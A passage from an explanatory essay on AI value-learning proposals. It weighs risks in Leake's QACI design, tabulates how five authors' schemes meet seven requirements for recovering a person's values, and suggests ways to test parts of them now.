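Leake's design reduces some of these risks. Every version of the woman starts the day rested and with the same values, so only the notes can drift. Errors in the notes could still build up. If each day carried a 0.1 per cent chance of an error that no later version noticed, a chain of 1,000 days would have about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. The question may also be a fink, in the sense discussed earlier. When she reads it, she will realise that she is probably in a counterfactual and that her answer could determine the future of the world, and that pressure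 may change her values.

QACI could work for someone who has died, but only if she stored the two blocks of data while alive. It can't work for a patient who never stored them, or for an animal that can't write. As published, it defines a goal mathematically but gives no method for building an AI that would pursue it.

### How the proposals meet the seven requirements

The table compares the proposals as their authors describe them, assuming that each step works.

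| Requirement | Lewis | Armstrong | Ku | Kosoy | Leake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the agent | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Yes | By finding her data |
| Draw the boundary | Assumed | Her brain | Her brain | The program she runs | Not needed |
| Separate beliefs, preferences and errors | By charity | By labels in mental models | By fit and her own standards | By competence and simplicity | Left to her |
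| Cope with a new picture of the world | Unclear | Partly | Assumed | Partly | Left to her |
| Handle conflicts and gaps | Unclear | By weighting, but fills gaps | By weighting possible futures | By fitting one function | Left to her |
| Work when she isn't running | Yes | With a simulation | With a simulation | Yes | Only if she prepared |
| Allow checking on known cases | By intuition | Small examples | Very small examples | Small examples | Barely |

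Researchers could test parts of these proposals long before anyone can read a brain. Armstrong's combining rule needs only a set of weighted comparisons, so researchers could collect these in a survey and ask respondents whether they accept the resulting compromises. Kosoy's formula could be applied to simulated agents in small worlds, where a computer can list every policy and programmers know which reward they built in. The most useful test agents would be deliberately flawed, such as one that plans well in some situations and badly in others, because a formula that recovered the right goal only for competent agents would be no improvement on inverse reinforcement learning.
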